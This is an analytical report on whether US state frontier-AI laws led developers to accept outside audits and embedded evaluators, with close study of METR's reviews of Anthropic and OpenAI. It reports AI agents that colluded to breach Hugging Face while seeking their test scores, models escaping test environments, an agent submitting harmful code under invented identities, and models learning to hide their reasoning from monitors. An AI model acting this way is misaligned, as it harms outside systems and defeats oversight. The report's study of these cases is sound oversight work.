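Three American states passed frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026, and by December six large companies had agreed to hire outside auditors. The laws may have changed what developers regard as normal, but other events in the same months could also explain the agreements. OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, more than a thousand AI company employees signed a petition, Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, and the White House put pressure on the whole industry. No developer has yet faced a compulsory audit, because the Illinois audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. So far, the state laws can have influenced companies mainly through the documents companies must publish and what managers expect to come next.

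| Date | Step | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework, and other developers follow | Beyond-compliance practice |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate framework for California's SB 53 | Compliance, 13 days early |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause and commits to publishing risk reports | Retreat from one beyond-compliance practice and adoption of another |
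| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework | Compliance with Californian and EU rules |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic promises outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI promises to follow | Beyond-compliance practice, once carried out |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord that includes outside audits | Promise of anticipatory adoption, with some elements that go further |
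| 3 December 2026 | The same companies agree to hire auditors by 31 December | Promise of anticipatory adoption |

### Safety frameworks before and after California's law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy two years before California enacted SB 53. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. So on frameworks, companies mostly influenced legislators. Governments also had some influence, since the major American developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to keep to their frameworks.

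As California's SB 53 approached, the leading developers began to keep separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major developer to do so. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as its "voluntary safety policy", which could go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them.

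OpenAI made a similar division five months later. In its announcement of the Frontier Governance Framework, dated 28 May, OpenAI (2026) named only the Californian law and the EU code of practice. A law-firm alert on Mondaq says that OpenAI designed the framework to fit the laws of all three states and released it on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, which would suggest that OpenAI was preparing for Illinois. But the House voted on 27 May, the day before the date on OpenAI's announcement.

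OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also looks like ordinary compliance. OpenAI presents it as the framework that California requires and as the public summary it owes under the EU code. California's requirement had already applied for almost five months. The framework does little to prepare for an Illinois audit, since OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts and leaves the yearly review to its own staff. Practices that go beyond the law remain in an older document, the Preparedness Framework.

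Critics see this division as a way to keep ambitious promises unenforceable. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding precautions to them, while the detailed commitments stay in the voluntary policy. An auditor would therefore probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that the framework contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses its models internally. In a reply summarised on the blog thezvi, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both the framework and the changes to the voluntary policy as necessary for flexibility.

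That defence has some force, because if a company could be fined for missing an ambitious target, its lawyers would advise it not to set one. A separate voluntary policy may preserve targets that would otherwise disappear. OpenAI gives the more technical reason that its Preparedness Framework defines catastrophic risk differently from the laws and covers models below the legal computing thresholds. Even so, one of the clearest effects of the new laws on developers' conduct is that, once written promises became enforceable, the companies wrote separate documents for those they wanted to keep voluntary.

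European rules may have shaped these documents as much as American ones did. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a safety framework for any developer to copy. METR based it mainly on the EU code and included a section on independent external assessors. A developer that used it could appear to exceed American legal requirements while doing what it had already agreed to do in Europe.

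It is also doubtful that developers followed their frameworks more strictly once SB 53 was in force. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes two disputes from February 2026. In one, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure.

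Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update made a model materially more capable. It released a version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later said it had run additional ones.

In both cases, outsiders used published frameworks to question companies, but no independent body had the power to decide, before the release, what the framework meant. A watchdog chose these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often developers keep their promises.

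### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The most important evidence against a rising norm is that Anthropic, the company that had promised the most, weakened its safety policy in February 2026. The policy had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed that language and turned protection against theft by foreign governments from a future requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry.

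Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company would let less careful competitors take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, also argued that crossing a capability threshold under the old policy could trigger a ruinous slowdown, which put staff under great pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed it. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

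Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to view it more favourably. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted far more attention than a report admitting the risk. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy already let it relax its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without similar ones. They conclude that it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company would not follow.

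The new policy added some voluntary transparency. Anthropic committed to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. According to Williams and Freund, these reports largely overlap with what companies must report to regulators under SB 53 and the EU code, so the voluntary part is mainly making them public. Anthropic also published a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. The policy required outside review of the risk reports only in narrow circumstances, although in April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request an outside review (Anthropic, 2026).

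These changes fit the theory that reputation makes firms concentrate on what outsiders can see. A risk report is visible and fairly cheap to produce, while a company could lose its market position by pausing.

The timing raises the possibility that SB 53 crowded out Anthropic's stronger promise to pause. When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December, it wrote that the law would stop developers from "quietly" abandoning their transparency commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly abandoned the promise to pause and explained why at length. SB 53 did not prevent this because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the law requires transparency but not a pause.

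However, there is little sign that the law caused the change. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year, so the idea dates to early 2025, well before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic had also loosened an earlier promise before the signing. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model at the third level without fully doing so. Competition explains both changes better than the law does.

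A developer could weaken a promise and still act cautiously. In February 2026, the month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it had models of its powerful Mythos class but did not make them generally available, according to Amodei's reply to Calvin. It waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. No state law required the delay. By Amodei's own estimate, Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months. It offered the models to selected partners for cyberdefence in the meantime, so this was a delay rather than a full pause.

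### Which companies supported compulsory audits

Supporters of outside audits tried to include them in the California and New York laws, but neither final law required them, according to MultiState. When Illinois legislators considered the idea in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Google, xAI and Meta did not answer requests for comment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026).

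Trade groups objected to the audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards. The director of the American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition, called the audits an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers, as Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported. The start-up coalition's objection is weak because the audit requirement covers only developers with revenue above $500 million. TechNet's objection is stronger because auditors need something definite to check.

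The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* also describes amendments that clarified auditors' qualifications and protected confidential information, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic. Legislators moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue. The companies therefore supported a fairly mild version of scrutiny.

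OpenAI had a further reason to support the bill. It wants states to pass matching laws that Congress can then turn into a single national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's federal blueprint would write the main state laws into federal law and then prevent states from regulating the same matters. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, lists independent audits among the core elements of such a standard and warns against "policy creep" in the states.

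This resembles volunteering in order to prevent a stricter law, except that OpenAI asked for compulsory audits and was trying to avoid a growing variety of other state rules. It had reason to expect more such rules, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Anthropic's position follows more directly from its argument about pausing. If precautions disadvantage a company only when its rivals don't take them, the company should want a law that binds everyone. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that SB 315 adopted practices that leading developers already followed voluntarily, according to Infobae's *Illinois aprueba una ley pionera sobre seguridad para regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026). His examples were safety frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblower protection, but not independent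 audits. In June, Amodei went further and called for binding technical tests of frontier models, similar to those for aircraft.

Anthropic later shared a draft federal bill with Congress. After the draft leaked, Calvin objected that the bill would displace significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but pointed out that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, when supporting regulation was politically risky.

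Supporting an audit bill doesn't count as beyond-compliance practice because it isn't itself a safety measure, but it may be a sign of changing norms. Audit requirements had failed in two states, and by July one of the largest developers was publicly calling audits essential.

### The September pledges

The strongest candidate for a practice that goes beyond legal requirements came on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to adopt the idea. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that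 Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also welcomed Amodei's essay, but mentions no similar promise from either.

No American law requires this kind of access. From 2028, Illinois law will entitle auditors to the materials they need to check compliance, but not to ongoing access inside the company. Managers who expected the federal FRONTIER Act to pass might have wanted to practise for the licensed verifiers it would require, but its passage was too uncertain for preparation alone to explain the pledge.

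Anthropic carried out its pledge in October by admitting staff from METR, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This arrangement therefore counts as a practice, while Altman's statement was only a promise when he made it. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to the same report.

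Altman's promise is also the clearest sign of one developer following another, because he adopted a specific measure that Amodei had just proposed. But both were responding to the same events, and Altman had said the day before that OpenAI was considering slowing down. Making a promise within hours also took little effort. In Granovetter's terms, OpenAI's threshold for making the promise may have been just one other company moving first, but we can't tell whether its threshold for admitting evaluators was equally low.

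The companies' pledges may then have influenced policy. Six days later, California's governor told officials to consider whether verifiers should work on site at frontier companies. He could have been planning this already, but because the pledges came first, it is hard to argue that a legal requirement for on-site verifiers prompted the companies to offer them.

### From the accord to the December deadlines

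On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. They committed to this "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

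The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Companies do not have to publish the results, so an audit under the accord would give the public no scrutiny right, not even a right to a high-level summary, which Illinois will require developers to publish.

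The accord goes further than Illinois law in one respect, because its auditor must judge whether a company's controls work as intended, which is harder than checking whether the company followed its own framework. A company that carried this out would be hiring an auditor before Illinois required it to and having the auditor examine more than Illinois requires, but it would not meet the state's publication requirement.

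The accord set no dates, but on 3 December officials met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and agreed on several deadlines. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them all. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

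The companies can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Some auditors may start work before the standards they are supposed to check have been written. Anthropic may already satisfy this part of the accord through METR, because the accord allows either an auditor or an "evaluator".

A developer covered by the Illinois law that hires an auditor by 31 December will do so about a year before the law requires it. This is anticipatory adoption, but the term describes only the timing. A company may act early because it expects a law or because the president has asked it to. The White House is unlikely to have chosen the date to help companies prepare for state rules like those in Illinois, because it has strongly opposed them.

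### How well the other causes fit

The most plausible trigger for the September pledges is the July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei cited this incident and AI's growing ability to improve itself as the two main reasons for his new caution. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

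The incident also seems to have influenced the accord. The signatories promised to make sure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects this wording with disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments. These breaches caused no significant damage, and the state laws concentrate on risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so the clause is easier to trace to the incidents than to the statutes. The laws could have contributed indirectly if their reporting duties made companies more willing to disclose breaches, but there is no direct evidence of that.

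Employees added to the pressure. By 28 July, 1,134 people at frontier companies had signed a public statement asking the American government to support a way to slow AI development deliberately, according to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In the week of Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Embedded evaluators would be a sensible answer to such criticism, because employees can see whether the evaluators are there and what they are allowed to do. But the statement asked for government action on the pace of development, which is much more than either company promised. Coxon's resignation is also unlikely to have been the only cause of the plan, which came a few days later and required office space and negotiations with outside organisations.

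Share offerings are harder to assess as an explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public, and an outside check might reassure investors worried about lawsuits or a disaster. But investors also want growth, and Amodei was calling for slower progress. Altman had just said OpenAI would not list its shares until 2027, yet he made his promise at once. Share offerings also cannot explain why Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, since their shares were already publicly traded.

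The prospect of a federal law could have influenced both the pledges and the accord, because a company that hopes Congress will replace state rules with a single standard has reason to show that it can accept outside checks. However, the two developers that worked hardest for a national standard were also asking for compulsory audits. According to Gallagher, the White House had proposed in March to displace state AI laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. A company that only wanted to escape scrutiny could have supported that proposal and made no commitments.

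White House pressure best explains the accord and its deadlines. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that leading developers were cooperating with the administration partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The threat was not always severe. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) described a June executive order that asked for 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in an earlier version. But administration officials convened the September meeting and set the December dates with the companies. Google, Meta and xAI, which had said nothing to reporters about the Illinois audit bill in May, agreed to outside audits once the president asked.

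### Where the laws made a difference

The strongest evidence that the laws influenced AI developers is in the developers' documents. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new frameworks to satisfy particular statutes and said so. Writing these frameworks was a form of compliance, and it led both companies to separate their legal obligations from their voluntary practices.

The evidence that scrutiny laws led to voluntary practices is weakest for embedded evaluators. Amodei's main reasons for caution were technical, and Illinois had enacted its audit duty more than two months earlier. Other events that week do little to separate the causes. Three days before the pledges, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into outside systems. The California laws do not require developers to admit anyone, while the break-ins gave Anthropic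 an urgent reason to show that somebody else was checking its work.

The accord's audits are an intermediate case, because the White House brought the companies together but the Illinois law probably made it easier for them to agree. By September the largest developers expected to need an auditor by 2028, so promising to hire one sooner was a smaller commitment than it would have been a year before. OpenAI and Anthropic had also publicly supported compulsory audits, so refusing voluntary ones would have been awkward.

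Nvidia may be a better test case than the other signatories. It is known mainly for its chips, and the Illinois duty will apply to it only if it trains a model above the computing threshold. If Nvidia falls outside the law and still pays for a serious audit every year, its managers must have some reason other than preparing to comply.

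## What happened when outside evaluators examined AI developers

METR began reviewing Anthropic's unpublished risk documents in August 2025 and had been reading them for a year when Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators desks and badges. No American law required Anthropic to share them. California's governor signed SB 53 a month after the first review began, although the EU code of practice, which includes a commitment to external evaluation, was already public. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for duties that Anthropic's own safety policy might later impose.

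### What the first reviews corrected

In that pilot, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions they take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, and written answers to a checklist of assumptions. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to hide what it could do. METR wanted to test the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic let it contact staff privately. But METR had completed only one interview when it published its review, so it mostly had to trust Anthropic's answers.

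One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to conceal it. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reader of the published report could hardly have discovered this, because the evidence was in the company's internal records.

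Much of the effect of METR's review came before it was published. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of these, so the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low and considered the redactions small and justified.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It received answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it wasn't available when Anthropic decided to release the model.

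### A survey of sixteen employees

METR was more critical in May. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, mainly because the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy to show this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

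METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how little a survey of 16 Anthropic employees could establish. The key question was whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer. Employees also learned from the survey that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

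Five employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had seen only summaries of these follow-ups. It found no sign of strong pressure in them, but warned that employees may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when someone contacts them about a worrying one.

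METR found that the section of the company's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence outside the report, from METR's own tests and months of public use, suggested that the model could not automate research.

Anthropic's response was narrow. METR expected the company to clarify that one employee had not answered, so METR wrote an updated review that dropped one significant issue and one minor one. METR recommended that people read the original review instead. Both versions included the objections to the survey's design and a point that became important later, that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it.

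### Eleven weeks of evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two sections anyway. In October, it questioned how Anthropic had assessed the risk of misaligned behaviour but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Its second review, published on 5 November, covered automated research. METR compared the public and private versions of the report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

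METR released a longer assessment the same day, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times, and that the same kind of calculation gave 1.9 once METR included unreleased models. That difference is small given the uncertainty. More importantly, METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, a share that outsiders had no way to estimate.

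Outsiders can't check that figure either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment, shows that METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

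In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The second reason is serious, but the same redactions serve both purposes, so readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence Anthropic would have published if safety had been its only concern.

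The finding matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, the company said it did not believe it had reached that point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it looks as if the company has. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends well to both sides, so the estimate alone does not show whether Anthropic has reached it.

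McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how it measured up to its safety policy, along with new security measures. This was a larger response than the one in May. He also said the work had started well before Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators and was separate from that promise.

### OpenAI after the break-in

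Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes a report from the first half of 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine non-public evidence. METR studied whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately inside the company that built them. It gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its public report.

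Google and Meta accepted some outside examination months before they signed the White House accord. This is one of the better signs that the practice had spread beyond the two developers that campaigned for audits, although the EU code may partly explain why Google and Meta accepted it.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 28 July, METR published a list of what an independent investigation of such an incident should cover, including whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

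A much smaller investigation began the next day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions. The scope excluded OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The evidence the researchers saw included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated test would score them.

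OpenAI responded well to criticism of the data it had supplied. It had planned to give Wijk and colleagues two days of access, but invited them back to clear up questions raised by their first private report, and again after they noted in their second that the data were incomplete. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

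The investigators were also unusually open about the pressure they felt. They wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after the next incident. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a law requiring companies to submit to outside investigators after serious incidents, as American transport companies do after a crash.

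### The terms of access

| METR's work | Time | What the developer could remove or block | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, Anthropic | August to October 2025 | Confidential information | Nothing |
| Automated research section of the February report, Anthropic | March to May 2026 | Sensitive information, or the whole review | Nothing |
| Hugging Face incident, OpenAI | Six days on site, July and August 2026 | Any non-public information | Some figures, and the exact wording of all but 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning |
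| Pace of research, Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Any non-public information, but not METR's overall conclusions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the May review, METR said it wanted to end the general veto and let companies control only redactions. By November, it could publish its conclusions about risk even if Anthropic disagreed with them. Evaluators can therefore negotiate better terms without a law. But Anthropic removed far more material under the new terms than it had before, probably because METR was now examining the company's most valuable research data.

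METR doesn't charge developers for its reviews and relies on donations. It reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It also accepts free use of developers' models, worth roughly $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes a separate incident in which a thief used METR's free credits for three weeks before anyone noticed, partly because METR's own researchers use so many. METR had also accidentally loaded sensitive model data into a database that outsiders could have reached through a bug. It found no evidence that anyone had taken the data, but developers can fairly cite such lapses when they limit what evaluators may take away.

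On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture to provide its first embedded evaluators. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models and try to provoke them into misbehaving. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments. METR was discussing joining the programme with its own money.

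The size of that commitment counts in its favour, because a company that wanted only a good press release could have spent much less. But it also gives Accenture a reason to keep its client happy. The auditors in Gujarat became more honest when a central fund paid them and researchers assigned them to plants at random. Accenture has neither protection while Anthropic both chooses and pays it.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment or other reward should depend on its findings. A direct fee like Accenture's can meet the third condition if Anthropic must pay it regardless of what Accenture finds.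 The second is harder for consulting companies in general to meet, because one that also earned large sums helping clients use a developer's products would fail it.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address the concern about investors and personal connections. Its record is a better defence, since it published two findings in 2026 that embarrassed Anthropic.

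METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. A developer can reward a friendly evaluator by inviting it back, and Wijk and colleagues admitted that they had future invitations in mind. If the letter's third condition covers such rewards, no evaluator that works by invitation can be sure of meeting it.

### When a developer refuses

Two days before Amodei's September pledge, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute, a government body, had tested earlier Anthropic models by agreement. It had seen models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and its findings had led Anthropic to change its defences. It could still examine Mythos 5.1 later, but any findings would come too late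 to change the safeguards before launch.

Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. The previous model, Mythos 5, took 17 of them. One agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and posed as several invented people to win approval for it, but a human rejected the code. The institute had switched off some safeguards, so the tests do not measure how often agents would take such actions in ordinary use.

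The evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic was punishing the institute for bad news. Anthropic accepted that its own security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to the episode, and it paused some external cybersecurity evaluations while it tightened containment. It had also limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but that doesn't fully explain the refusal, because it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let the institute test it. Neither side has said that their cooperation is over.

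Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. Two dismissed OpenAI employees have linked their dismissals to their contacts with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may become more careful about what they tell evaluators.

### Which outcomes a legal right could change

A right to test models before release would have made the clearest difference in the Mythos 5.1 refusal, because Anthropic would have needed a legal reason to refuse. None of the American frontier AI laws creates such a right. The Illinois audits will be annual, so a developer could release several models between them. A British right would also have to apply to a company based in California, which might respond by not offering the model in Britain.

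Laws can more easily remove a developer's veto over publication. Anthropic could have suppressed the whole May review, but a developer that must publish a redacted copy of its Illinois audit will not have that option. A law could also prevent a company from choosing which questions an investigator may ask after an incident. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents but gives no independent investigator the right to examine their causes.

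The November redactions might have been similar under the Illinois law, which also lets developers remove trade secrets. The federal FRONTIER Act would do more, because officials would get the verifiers' reports directly and could challenge excessive redactions. The public still couldn't see some of the evidence, but someone other than the evaluator and the developer could check it.

A right of access would not have improved the 16-person survey, since METR already had the questions and Anthropic was free to disagree with METR's criticism. An Illinois auditor would check whether Anthropic had followed its framework, which the company could do even if its method were weak. The threshold for accelerating research is in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the auditor would have no duty to check whether Anthropic had crossed it unless the company wrote it into the framework it keeps for legal purposes.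 The verifiers in the federal bill would judge whether precautions were adequate, so they could object to both the survey and the threshold.

Employees who talk to outside evaluators would need separate protection. The Illinois act covers reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, which usually won't include an outside evaluator.

A legal right could also make evaluators more candid. Wijk and colleagues softened some decisions partly because a developer that disliked their report could refuse the next investigation. They would have had less reason to do so if OpenAI had been unable to refuse. However, Anthropic gave METR more than METR expected and let it question staff privately, and a company whose lawyers were deciding what the law required it to hand over might offer less.

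## How far findings from other industries carry over to fast-moving AI

Outsiders who changed companies' conduct could usually measure the harm, or at least notice it, and often had an agreed limit to compare it with. They also usually understood what they found, and the company depended on somebody who cared about it. Good practice spread where competitors could copy it and managers had years to get used to it. Only some of these conditions hold for AI developers, so the evidence from mills, mines and factories carries over unevenly.

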